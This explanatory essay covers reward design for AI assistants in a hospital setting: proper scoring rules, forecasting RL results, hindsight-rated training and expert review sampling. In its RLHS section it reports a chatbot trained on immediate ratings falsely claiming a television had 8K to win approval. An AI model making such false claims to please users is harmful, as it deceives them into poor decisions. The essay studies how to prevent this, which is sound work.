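Suppose a physician asks the assistant whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. If training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, an assistant that assigns readmission a 70% probability will answer yes, and so will one that is certain. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a paper on training language models to express uncertainty, calls this a key limitation of right-or-wrong rewards, because they encourage a model to guess when it is unsure. The hospital would do better to ask for a probability and score that.

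Scoring an assistant by the probability it gave to the actual outcome rewards exaggeration. If the assistant's estimate is 70% and it reports a probability q, its expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1. The assistant therefore scores best by always claiming certainty in whichever outcome it considers more likely.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, removes this incentive. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

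Brier score = (q − y)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores 1, and, as Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the forecaster's belief is p and the report is q, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

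The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so an honest report has the smallest expected loss. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and it is strictly proper if every other report has a larger expected loss. For someone whose belief is 70%, reporting 70% has an expected loss of 0.21, and reporting 100% has an expected loss of 0.30. The table also includes the log loss, another strictly proper rule, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

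| Report, when the belief is 70% | Average probability given to the actual outcome (higher is better) | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) | Expected log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | infinite |

A proper scoring rule guarantees only that an assistant gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. An assistant whose only information is that 20% of patients return can forecast 20% for everyone and be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events it rates 20% likely happen 20% of the time. Its expected Brier score is 0.16. Another assistant might correctly separate the half of patients with a 5% risk from the half with a 35% risk. It is just as well calibrated, but its expected score is lower, and therefore better, at about 0.14. Xu, Tang and colleagues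 (2026) note in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that proper scores reward both calibration and sharpness, which means making forecasts as far from the average as the evidence allows.

When an assistant searches the patient's record before it answers, missed evidence can add to its loss. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the avoidable loss into an information gap, from evidence the model failed to find, and a reporting gap, from misjudging the evidence it found. Suppose the notes the assistant read support a 70% risk, but the full record would show that half of such patients have a 90% risk and half have a 50% risk. If the assistant reports 80%, the information gap averages 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01. A single reward based on the outcome covers both gaps, so the hospital doesn't have to grade the search separately.

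### Training on events that have resolved

Researchers have tested outcome rewards on forecasts of public events, because prediction markets and news archives supply thousands of questions with dated answers. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, and then on a larger set that added 100,000 software-generated questions. For each question, they chose a date before it closed, showed the model headlines from before that date and asked for a probability. The reward was the negative Brier score. They used each question only once, in chronological order, because the model would have learned the answers on a second pass.

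On 1,265 later questions, the model's average Brier score fell from 0.215 before training to 0.190 after it, with seven forecasts combined per question. That beat OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, which scored 0.202. Market prices at the same moment scored 0.151, so training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the model and the market. The best version trained on 10,000 questions scored 0.199, so combining forecasts and adding questions account for only part of the gain.

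The team also simulated a one-share bet on every question, based on the difference between the model's forecast and the market price. The model earned $52 on a stake of $433. Almost all of the profit came from questions the market put at 40–60%, and the model did no better than chance when it bet against a confident market.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The predictor, which is being trained, reads only news from before a cutoff date and forecasts whether an event will happen. The resolver, which is not trained, reads later news and records whether the event happened, without seeing the forecast. The resolver sometimes makes mistakes, but these can't depend on how persuasive the forecast was. A reward model reads the answer it is scoring, so persuasive wording can affect the score.

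Qwen3-32B, an open model, was trained on 5,120 questions and tested on 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Training improved its Brier score by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without the training. Qwen3-32B's calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies when forecasts are sorted into ten groups, fell by half, from 0.218 to 0.104. On 500 software-generated questions, its Brier score improved less, by 19%.

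These are large gains, but the untrained model had scored barely better than a forecaster who always says 50%, so it could improve a lot just by learning to use the probability scale.

Both experiments used past events. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained three small open models on live questions. Each evening the system stored the models' searches and forecasts for questions due to resolve the next day. The following evening it looked up the answers, discarded the roughly one-third of questions for which it found none, and updated the models using the negative Brier score as the reward. Over eight days, accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. A hospital could train models the same way on next-day laboratory results.

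### Why forecasts drifted to 0% and 100%

Training a model with a proper scoring rule can still go wrong. In Turtel and Franklin's experiments, one version of the model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and many at exactly 0% or 100%. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance, it reasoned that this was very unlikely and gave a probability of 0.000.

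The team blamed the way the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scales rewards. GRPO draws several forecasts for the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes forecasts with a positive result more likely and the others less likely. The division keeps training stable in mathematics and coding, but it removes information about the size of the errors, which the Brier score relies on to be proper.

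Suppose the true probability is 70% and the model gives two forecasts, 70% and 90%. The table shows the result for the 90% forecast, and the 70% forecast always gets the opposite result.

| | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward minus group average** | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| **After dividing by the standard deviation** | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

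Without the division, training moves the model away from 90% and toward the honest forecast of 70%. The division reverses this, because each of the frequent small gains then counts as much as each of the occasional large losses.

Ye and colleagues worked out which probability the model is then rewarded for reporting. For large groups of forecasts, the division replaces each outcome's true probability with that probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, rescaled so that the results sum to one. In the example, this turns 70% into (0.7/0.04) / (0.7/0.04 + 0.3/0.16), or about 90%. Once the model's forecasts are split evenly between 90% and 95%, the rewarded probability rises to about 97%, so the drift reinforces itself. With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

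The first fix is to drop the division. When Turtel, Franklin and colleagues did this, the share of forecasts in the extreme ranges fell to 7.9%, but some answers mixed Chinese with English or turned into gibberish. They then added penalties for foreign-language passages, nonsense and missing explanations. With these penalties and the larger set of questions, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme and gibberish was rarer. They also tried ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline from each reward without dividing, and it gave the best accuracy and calibration among the models trained on 10,000 questions. Calibration error is a better guide than the share of extreme forecasts, since some events really are nearly certain. It was 0.062 in the final ReMax model, against 0.089 before training.

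Ye and colleagues also dropped the division. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search for news and forecast the same event on several dates. On one test set, its Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Many of the questions have several possible outcomes, and the score adds up the squared errors for all of them. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771. When they restored the division, the forecasts got worse, although the model picked the right outcome about as often. A hospital that tracked only the share of correct predictions would not have noticed that the forecasts had got worse.

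### The choice of scoring rule

Forecasters get their best expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule by reporting what they believe, but the rules punish particular errors differently. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five of these rules as rewards for the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). They trained on 7,076 questions about news events, without dividing by the standard deviation, and tested on 965.

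| Reward in training | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²). The beta scores generalize the Brier score by giving errors more weight in a chosen range, which is low probabilities for Beta(2,8) and probabilities near 50% for Beta(8,8). All five rewards improved on the original model, and four of them performed similarly. The team tested only one base model, mostly with one training run per rule, and the small differences between the Brier and log versions changed when the team repeated those runs. Training on outcomes clearly mattered more than the choice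 of rule, except for Beta(8,8), which left calibration almost as poor as before.

AUROC, shown in the last column, depends only on how a model ranks the cases. It rose only from 0.725 to between 0.735 and 0.751, while four of the five rewards cut the calibration error by about half or more. So most of these models learned to state their uncertainty much better but to tell cases apart only a little better. Better calibration is still valuable to a physician, who needs to know when to distrust an answer. There is more room to improve when training also covers the search for evidence, as in *AlphaBet*, and Ye and colleagues found gains in both the evidence and the reporting.

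The choice of scoring rule could matter more for rare dangers than it did here. Suppose the assistant gives a tumor a 1% or 0.1% chance, and the biopsy finds it. The Brier losses are 0.980 and 0.998, almost the same, while the log losses are 4.6 and 6.9. The log score therefore strongly discourages the assistant from calling a cancer nearly impossible. But it also lets a few surprising cases dominate training, which is why the forecasting teams limited reported probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

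### From forecasts to ordinary answers

Clinicians mostly want a diagnosis or a recommendation, and a probability alone is of little use to them. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes a method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, that asks the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. The reward combines correctness with a proper score for the confidence. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier loss, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of at most p − p(1 − p), or p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the most likely answer and stating its real confidence.

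This works only for some proper scores. With the log score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which scores zero. The Brier score avoids this because an answer with probability p of being right scores p² on average, which is never negative.

The hospital could use this method wherever an answer contains a claim that later events will settle, such as a suspected diagnosis that a biopsy will confirm or exclude. The outcome scores only that claim, not the rest of the answer. An assistant that predicts a safe recovery for a bad reason scores the same as one that predicts it for a good reason, even though the physician also reads the reason. Lee and colleagues describe a related problem in training forecasters, where a model can earn a good reward on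 a yes-or-no question without reasoning well. They suggest extra rewards for the reasoning and for sub-questions.

### Rating answers with hindsight

Some answers contain no checkable prediction, but the user could still judge them better later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) still use ratings, but collect them after showing raters a simulated outcome of following the advice. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

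The argument depends on the difference between a conversation's foresight value and its hindsight value. The foresight value is how well the user expects things to turn out, given what they believe when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is how well things should turn out according to a model of the world that wasn't given the conversation. An answer can raise the foresight value by leading the user to a better decision or by making them more hopeful about the decision they were going to make anyway, but it can raise the hindsight value only by changing the decision.

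In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest that has it. Options A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give a resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer chose it, delighted at that moment because B appeared to meet the need for $428 less than C. A rater who finds out that the television lacks 8K will mark the same conversation down, so the false claim isn't rewarded. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

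The simulation doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't gain from them. Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the 7-billion-parameter model they were training. They measured true utility, which is −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature, 0 if the customer buys nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid. It averaged −0.71 after training on immediate ratings, 0.18 with the large simulator and 0.12 with the small one.

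Two hundred people recruited online then tried the chatbots, half using a model trained on immediate ratings and half using one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants had to find a product with a given feature and could ask the chatbot about features and prices. They decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose to keep the product or return it.

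| | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained on hindsight ratings (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate rating** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Hindsight rating** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **True utility** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret** | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for anyone who relies on approval ratings. Participants at first rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. An A/B test like those OpenAI ran before the GPT-4o update would have found no difference between them.

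The study also found that immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the one trained on immediate ratings. Training on the ratings thus seems to have made them much less informative, which is another reason to remeasure any statistical correction after every round of training.

Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots on shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course, with Llama-3.1-70B playing both the customer and the rater. To check whether Llama was a good substitute for people, they asked people to choose between two shops' chatbots in ten scenarios. Llama's choice matched the majority's in all ten, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. The main study used human participants, but they spent no money, received no television and learned the outcome within minutes. Hindsight training on shopping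 made little difference on a separate test of sycophancy, which measured how far answers shifted with the user's stated preferences. The score was 0.667, compared with 0.685 for the original model and 0.700 after training on immediate ratings.

Hindsight also doesn't show users the options they didn't take. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended one for $950 and didn't mention a $770 model with the same racks. The customer would have learned that the racks were adjustable and been satisfied. Liang and colleagues also trained a version whose raters saw the facts about every option. A simulation can supply those facts, but they are usually unavailable in a clinic.

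The bronchitis case is similar. A physician who learns that the patient recovered after the antibiotic will probably rate the advice more highly than before, although most such patients recover without it. Hindsight would help only if the simulated outcome included how often similar patients recover without an antibiotic. The hospital could take those rates from clinical trials, which again do not depend on what the assistant said.

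### Where the experts' grade misses something

Outcome labels also help when the expert standard is flawed. If the hospital trains a model to reproduce radiologists' grades, a correct answer that differs from theirs counts as an error. Slides from the US National Academies describe a study that avoided this limit, in which Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' reported knee pain from X-rays of the knee.

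Doctors usually grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the scale doesn't measure.

The team trained the network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 from another 1,295. On a 100-point pain scale, Black patients in the test group scored 10.6 points worse than the others. Among patients with the same radiologists' grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43%, or 4.7 times as much as the grade. The network also accounted for 2.0 times as much of the income gap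 in pain as the grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the education gap. Since the network's only input was the X-ray, at least part of the pain that the grade didn't explain had a visible cause in the knee.

The result depended on the training patients as well as the label. When the team removed all Black patients from the training data, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. With training sets of the same size that included Black patients, it accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

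Pain is much closer than the grade to what the doctor is trying to treat. But it is subjective, and patients reported it at about the time of the X-ray, so it is not an outcome in the same sense as a resolved forecast. The network's score was also associated with later pain. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those with a score one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

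The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade, so it is a poor guide to any single patient's pain. It was also trained partly on expert judgment, since the team trained it to predict the grade and 18 other X-ray features alongside the pain score. Using its score instead of the grade to choose candidates for knee replacement would have doubled the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify, from 11% to 22%. The study did not test whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

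Few hospitals could repeat the exercise with the records they have. According to the slides, every hospital's image archive holds X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, but X-rays paired with patients' own reports of pain are much harder to find. Pierson and colleagues could use such pairs because thousands of patients in a long-running federal study had answered questions about their knees at each visit.

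## The case for sending disputed answers to experts

Many answers never have a known outcome, so an expert has to judge whether they were right. If 88% of the answers in a random audit are correct, the physician spends about 29 of the 33 hours confirming correct answers. With disagreement-weighted sampling, the hospital is more likely to send an answer to an expert the more raters or models disagree about it, because an expert's label should add the most information where existing judgments conflict.

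The argument is stronger for experts than for ordinary raters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) paid contractors to compare short video clips, at three to five seconds per pair. They estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, so collecting fewer labels would have saved little money. Five thousand reviews by a physician would take more than 400 hours.

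### Where a disagreement score comes from

The simplest source is several people's ratings of the same answer. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, score a case by the chance that two ratings drawn at random from those it received will differ:

disagreement = 1 − Σ p²

where p is the share of raters who chose each label. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 0.5 if raters split evenly between "correct" and "wrong".

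In the hospital, where clinicians rate one answer in twenty, few answers will ever have two ratings. A committee of models can take the raters' place. The hospital could train several reward models on different samples of its ratings, show each of them the same set of draft answers and let each vote for the best. Vote entropy measures how widely the votes spread:

vote entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is now the share of the committee that voted for each draft. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, divide this by the logarithm of the number of models, so that the score runs from 0 to 1. With six models, a 5–1 split scores 0.25, a 3–3 split scores 0.39, and six different choices score 1. The committee has to be varied for this to work. He and colleagues first asked models to imitate individual experts, which produced little variation, and found much more disagreement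 between models from different companies.

The models in a committee can also be unsure without disagreeing. Suppose six reward models each give the correction in the bronchitis case a 50% chance of beating the answer that names an antibiotic. The comparison is probably a toss-up, and one more label would improve them little. If three models instead put the chance at 95% and three at 5%, the average is still 50%, but three of the models are confidently wrong, and a label would show which three. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) therefore discards pairs on which the individual models are unsure, roughly those with predictions between 29% and 71%. This filter helped only a little in the paper's tests.

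A hospital can also compare a user's rating with an automatic check. If a physician gives a thumbs-up to an answer that names an antibiotic, but a guideline checker flags the answer, it goes to an expert. This is the most direct way to find answers that are approved but wrong, and it needs only one rating per answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a similar procedure for labeling text in several languages, in which an expert reviewed cases where people's labels conflicted with a language model's. In several cases, the model's label reflected something the annotators had overlooked. The annotators saw the model's output only after giving their own label, which kept them from following it. A hospital should likewise record the physician's rating before showing any automatic verdict. None of these scores can detect a mistake that all the raters and models share.

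### From query by committee to reward models

Singhal and colleagues trace the idea to query by committee, which Seung and colleagues proposed in 1992. The method keeps several models that all fit the labels collected so far, and collects a new label where they disagree. Any label the expert gives there will contradict at least one model, whereas a label where they all agree would probably confirm them all. Freund and colleagues proved in 1997 that, under idealized conditions, this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan applied vote entropy to the method in 1999.

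Christiano and colleagues applied the method to reward models, training three of them on human comparisons of clips from Atari games and simulated robots. They then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random.

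Later experiments were also mixed. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues went back to random choice for nine Atari games because the committee had not improved results and had slowed training. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), choosing by disagreement helped a simulated robot learn to open a drawer but made no difference on some other tasks. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain comparisons, though random choice achieved most of that performance.

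The size of the pool may explain some of these results. For *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each answered 100 questions about paths through a maze. Choosing questions at random did slightly better than choosing them by disagreement when the algorithm picked 15 from one person's 100, but slightly worse when it picked from all 600. A small pool contains few revealing cases, but a hospital with 10,000 answers a month would have many.

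### Labels saved in recent experiments

The largest reported saving in comparisons comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). A 9-billion-parameter model trained with fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. For each prompt, the model generated 16 answers, and a committee of 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which answer in each pair a rater would choose. The rater saw the pair on which those predictions varied most. For a prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

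Choosing which pairs to compare accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues also updated the model after every 64 comparisons, and doing this with randomly chosen pairs already worked much better than ordinary RLHF. They simulated the raters with a reward model trained on real human feedback.

*AERO* isolates the effect of selection better. Singhal and colleagues sent prompts that closely split the committee's vote to a fixed reward model that stood in for human raters, and let the committee label the rest. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their method used 31,500 outside labels and scored higher on a standard test of following instructions than the closest competing method, which used 45,300, and a method without active selection, which used 64,000. In a separate experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, picking the same share of prompts at random gave a lower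 average win rate at every labeling budget they compared.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that choosing comparisons by uncertainty gave no consistent advantage over choosing at random across several models of up to 7 billion parameters, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. They suggest that a well-trained model's answers are already varied enough for a random sample to be informative. Their method used the language model's uncertainty about its own answers instead of a committee's votes, which may explain why *AERO* did better. However, *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that selection methods perform more alike on larger models, so a hospital with a large commercial model should expect smaller savings than these experiments found. The extra computing would matter less to the hospital, since each label takes five minutes of a physician's time.

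In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose the better answer in every pair, then trained a reward model on its choices. They concentrated human labels on pairs where the reward model disagreed with GPT-4o's choice or barely agreed, because GPT-4o had often chosen differently from people on those pairs. On a set of chatbot conversations, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy at predicting people's preferences from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a set of summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on random pairs brought only marginal gains.

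Selection produced only part of this improvement. Xu and colleagues also entered each human label several times in the training data and removed many of GPT-4o's doubtful labels. Without these two steps, accuracy on the conversations after five rounds was 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. A hospital that adds 400 expert labels to 10,000 automatic ones could have the same problem, because the automatic labels would outweigh the corrections.

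All four experiments measured which answers raters or their substitutes preferred, so at best they show how to collect fewer approval ratings. A study by He and colleagues tested the idea on expert judgments of what was correct. Six language models labeled 6,595 remarks by mathematics tutors, using a guide with 30 categories that two education experts had drafted. Without seeing the models' votes, each expert then labeled 60 of the disputed remarks and gave reasons, which took about 2.8 hours. Another model used these labels and reasons to rewrite the guide.

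With the new guide, the six models' combined labels matched the experts' agreed labels on 64.9% of 4,032 other remarks, compared with 53.4% for the first draft and 57.8% for a version the experts had revised by hand over six months. Asking the experts to edit a model's proposed changes to the guide had almost no effect, with 53.7% agreement at best. This suggests that reviewers should judge the disputed case themselves instead of approving a model's solution.

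The comparison makes the short method look somewhat better than it is. The experts labeled the disputed remarks after finishing their six-month project, so they could draw on everything they had learned from it. He et al. also didn't test a guide based on randomly chosen remarks, and the reasons alone might account for much of the gain.

### Predicting which cases need a second opinion

A hospital can also train a model to predict which answers its clinicians would disagree about. Raghu and colleagues did this for photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. A grade of 3 or higher means the patient should see a specialist promptly. On more than a fifth of the images, doctors disagreed about whether the grade was at least 3.

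Raghu and colleagues show that the obvious way to predict disagreement, which is to train a classifier to predict the grade and measure the spread of its predictions, overstates disagreement when doctors know things that the model doesn't. Suppose two groups of patients have identical photographs. The doctors, who have also read the medical histories, all give one group a grade of 1 and the other a grade of 3. The classifier predicts each grade with a probability of 50%, for a disagreement score of 0.5, although the doctors never disagree about a patient. A model trained on the doctors' actual disagreement scores would learn to predict 0.

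The same problem would arise in the hospital, because a model that reads only a question and its answer hasn't seen the patient. On the retinal images, the direct method distinguished high- from low-disagreement cases with an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.766 for the best version of the classifier.

Disagreement between doctors helps find errors only if the majority grade is more likely to be wrong when they disagree. The team checked this on a smaller set of images, most of which had more than ten individual grades. Each image also had a reference grade that three doctors had agreed on after discussion. The direct model's score predicted whether the majority grade would differ from the reference grade with an AUROC of 0.810. The score also ranked images by how far individual grades strayed from the reference, and did so about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades.

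To train such a model, the hospital would need second ratings on some of its answers, perhaps a thousand chosen at random. It could then score every new answer without asking anyone.

### Why the sample must be reweighted

A sample weighted toward disputed answers has a much higher error rate than the hospital's answers as a whole. Suppose the score marks 1,000 of the month's 10,000 answers as disputed, and experts review 300 of those and 100 of the rest.

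| | Answers | Reviewed | Found wrong | Weight per review | Estimated wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disputed** | 1,000 | 300 | 165 (55%) | 3.3 | 550 |
| **Undisputed** | 9,000 | 100 | 8 (8%) | 90 | 720 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 400 | 173 (43%) | | 1,270 (12.7%) |

The raw error rate of 43% makes the assistant look more dangerous than it is, because disputed answers were more likely to be selected. Inverse-probability weighting, which TikTok applies to its survey replies, corrects for this. A disputed answer had a 300 in 1,000 chance of selection, so it counts 3.3 times, while an undisputed answer had a 100 in 9,000 chance and counts 90 times. The weighted error rate is 12.7%. The hospital knows the weights exactly because it sets the chances of selection, whereas TikTok has to estimate its chances.

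More than half of the estimated errors are in undisputed answers, even though only 8% of those answers are wrong. If the experts had reviewed only disputed answers, the hospital could not have estimated the 720 errors in the undisputed ones.

The weighted estimate is also less precise than one from an ordinary audit of 400 randomly chosen answers. Its standard error is about 2.5 points, compared with 1.7, because each of the 100 undisputed reviews stands for 90 answers. To measure accuracy as precisely as possible, the hospital would review about 70 disputed and 330 undisputed answers, reducing the standard error to 1.5 points. But that split would find only about 65 errors, and a random sample about 51, while the original split found 173. A hospital that mainly wants examples of mistakes to train on should therefore review a much larger share of disputed answers than one that wants to know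 its error rate.

The weights also matter in training. A reward model trained on the 400 unweighted labels would learn that 43% of answers are wrong and would underrate good ones. With the weights, the eight errors among undisputed answers count for more in total than the 165 among disputed ones, so one mistaken label among the eight could distort the result. A second expert could recheck all eight in under an hour.

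### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X, uses disagreement to decide which ratings to trust. Contributors write notes that add context to posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first a simple majority decided which notes appeared. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the platform replaced that rule on February 28, 2022 with a bridging algorithm, which favors notes that appeal to people with different views. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the program's original title, sets out the model:

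predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who call most notes helpful. The product of viewpoints is positive when the note and the rater lean the same way, and negative when they lean opposite ways. The algorithm fits all these numbers to the ratings, with a penalty on large values. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the algorithm uses no information about anyone's politics. A viewpoint is a position on whatever scale best explains who agrees with whom.

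A note's rank depends only on its note term. Suppose the overall mean is 0.3 and all raters are equally generous but split into two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Note A averages 1.0 in the first camp and 0.2 in the second. Ignoring the penalty, a note term of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.4 fit both averages, since 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0 and 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2. Note B averages 0.8 in both camps, so its note term is 0.5 and its viewpoint is 0. If nine in ten raters belong to the first camp, note A has the higher average rating, 0.92 against 0.80. But the program displays a note only if its note term is at least 0.40, so it displays only note B.

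Some evidence suggests that the published notes are accurate. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the program in different languages, cites research by Allen and colleagues finding that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate in at least some domains. Outsiders can also check how the notes' statuses are calculated. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7% of them by running the public code, which confirms that the platform follows its published rule but not that the notes are true.

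Coverage is a bigger weakness. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) examines 529,847 notes that met every main requirement except the 0.40 threshold. About a third of them, 178,783, would pass if they received more ratings of the same quality. The penalty on the note term acts like about nine extra ratings pulling the term toward zero, so a note whose term would be 0.5 without the penalty needs about 36 ratings to reach 0.40. The platform recalculates scores every hour, so when a note stays hidden for longer, the reason is usually that too few people have rated it.

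The method needs many ratings, so it won't work for most of the hospital's answers, which a single physician reads once. It better suits material that many professionals use, such as a guideline summary, shared code or a standard answer to a common question. For example, the hospital group could write one answer about antibiotics for acute bronchitis and collect ratings of it from all its clinics. If physicians who prescribe antibiotics freely and those who avoid them both found it helpful, that would be much better evidence than a high average from only one group.

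The two sides must also be equally able to judge the answer. If infectious-disease specialists recognize an error that most other physicians miss, the algorithm will treat the specialists as a camp with a different viewpoint and give a low note term to an answer that corrects the error, because only they approve of it. The hospital should send such an answer to an expert. When the dispute is one of principle, the hospital may never find broad approval for either side.

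## The case for adjudication panels

A single expert may be no better at settling a disputed answer than the people who disagreed about it. A specialist reviewing an answer about bronchitis, for example, might hold an unusual view of antibiotics or misread a line in the record. On an adjudication panel, several experts weigh the evidence without knowing whether the physician who asked the question liked the answer.

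Much of what researchers know about panels comes from clinical trials. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes the usual arrangement. Doctors at each trial site first record whether a patient has had an outcome such as a stroke. They then send scans, notes or video to a central team, which assesses the outcome again. The central team's verdict usually replaces the site doctors' verdict. In the hospital group, the clinicians who rate answers correspond to the site doctors, and a panel would correspond to the central team.

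### Four ways to settle a label

In a majority vote, three or more experts judge the answer separately and the most common label wins. A tie-break, in which a third expert reads the answer only if the first two disagree, gives the same result as a three-person vote on a yes-or-no question with less work. If each expert errs independently 10% of the time, the first two disagree on 18% of answers. At five minutes a reading, a monthly audit of 400 answers then takes about 73 hours with a tie-break, compared with 100 hours if three experts read every answer and 33 if one does.

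The POINT trial, which tested a drug combination in 4,881 patients after a minor stroke or a brief warning stroke, had one more step in its tie-breaks. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* (Farrant, Easton and colleagues, 2019) explains that the trial's software picked two adjudicators at random from the relevant specialty, and a third stepped in if they disagreed. Because there were several diagnoses to choose from, the third could disagree with both, in which case the committee's chair decided.

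In discussion to consensus, the experts judge alone first and then talk through their disagreements until they agree on a label. This can bring out a fact that only one of them noticed. Suppose one reviewer sees in the record that the bronchitis patient also has chronic lung disease, which can make an antibiotic reasonable. She would lose a vote two to one, but in a discussion she can show the others that line in the record. However, the others may just follow a senior colleague.

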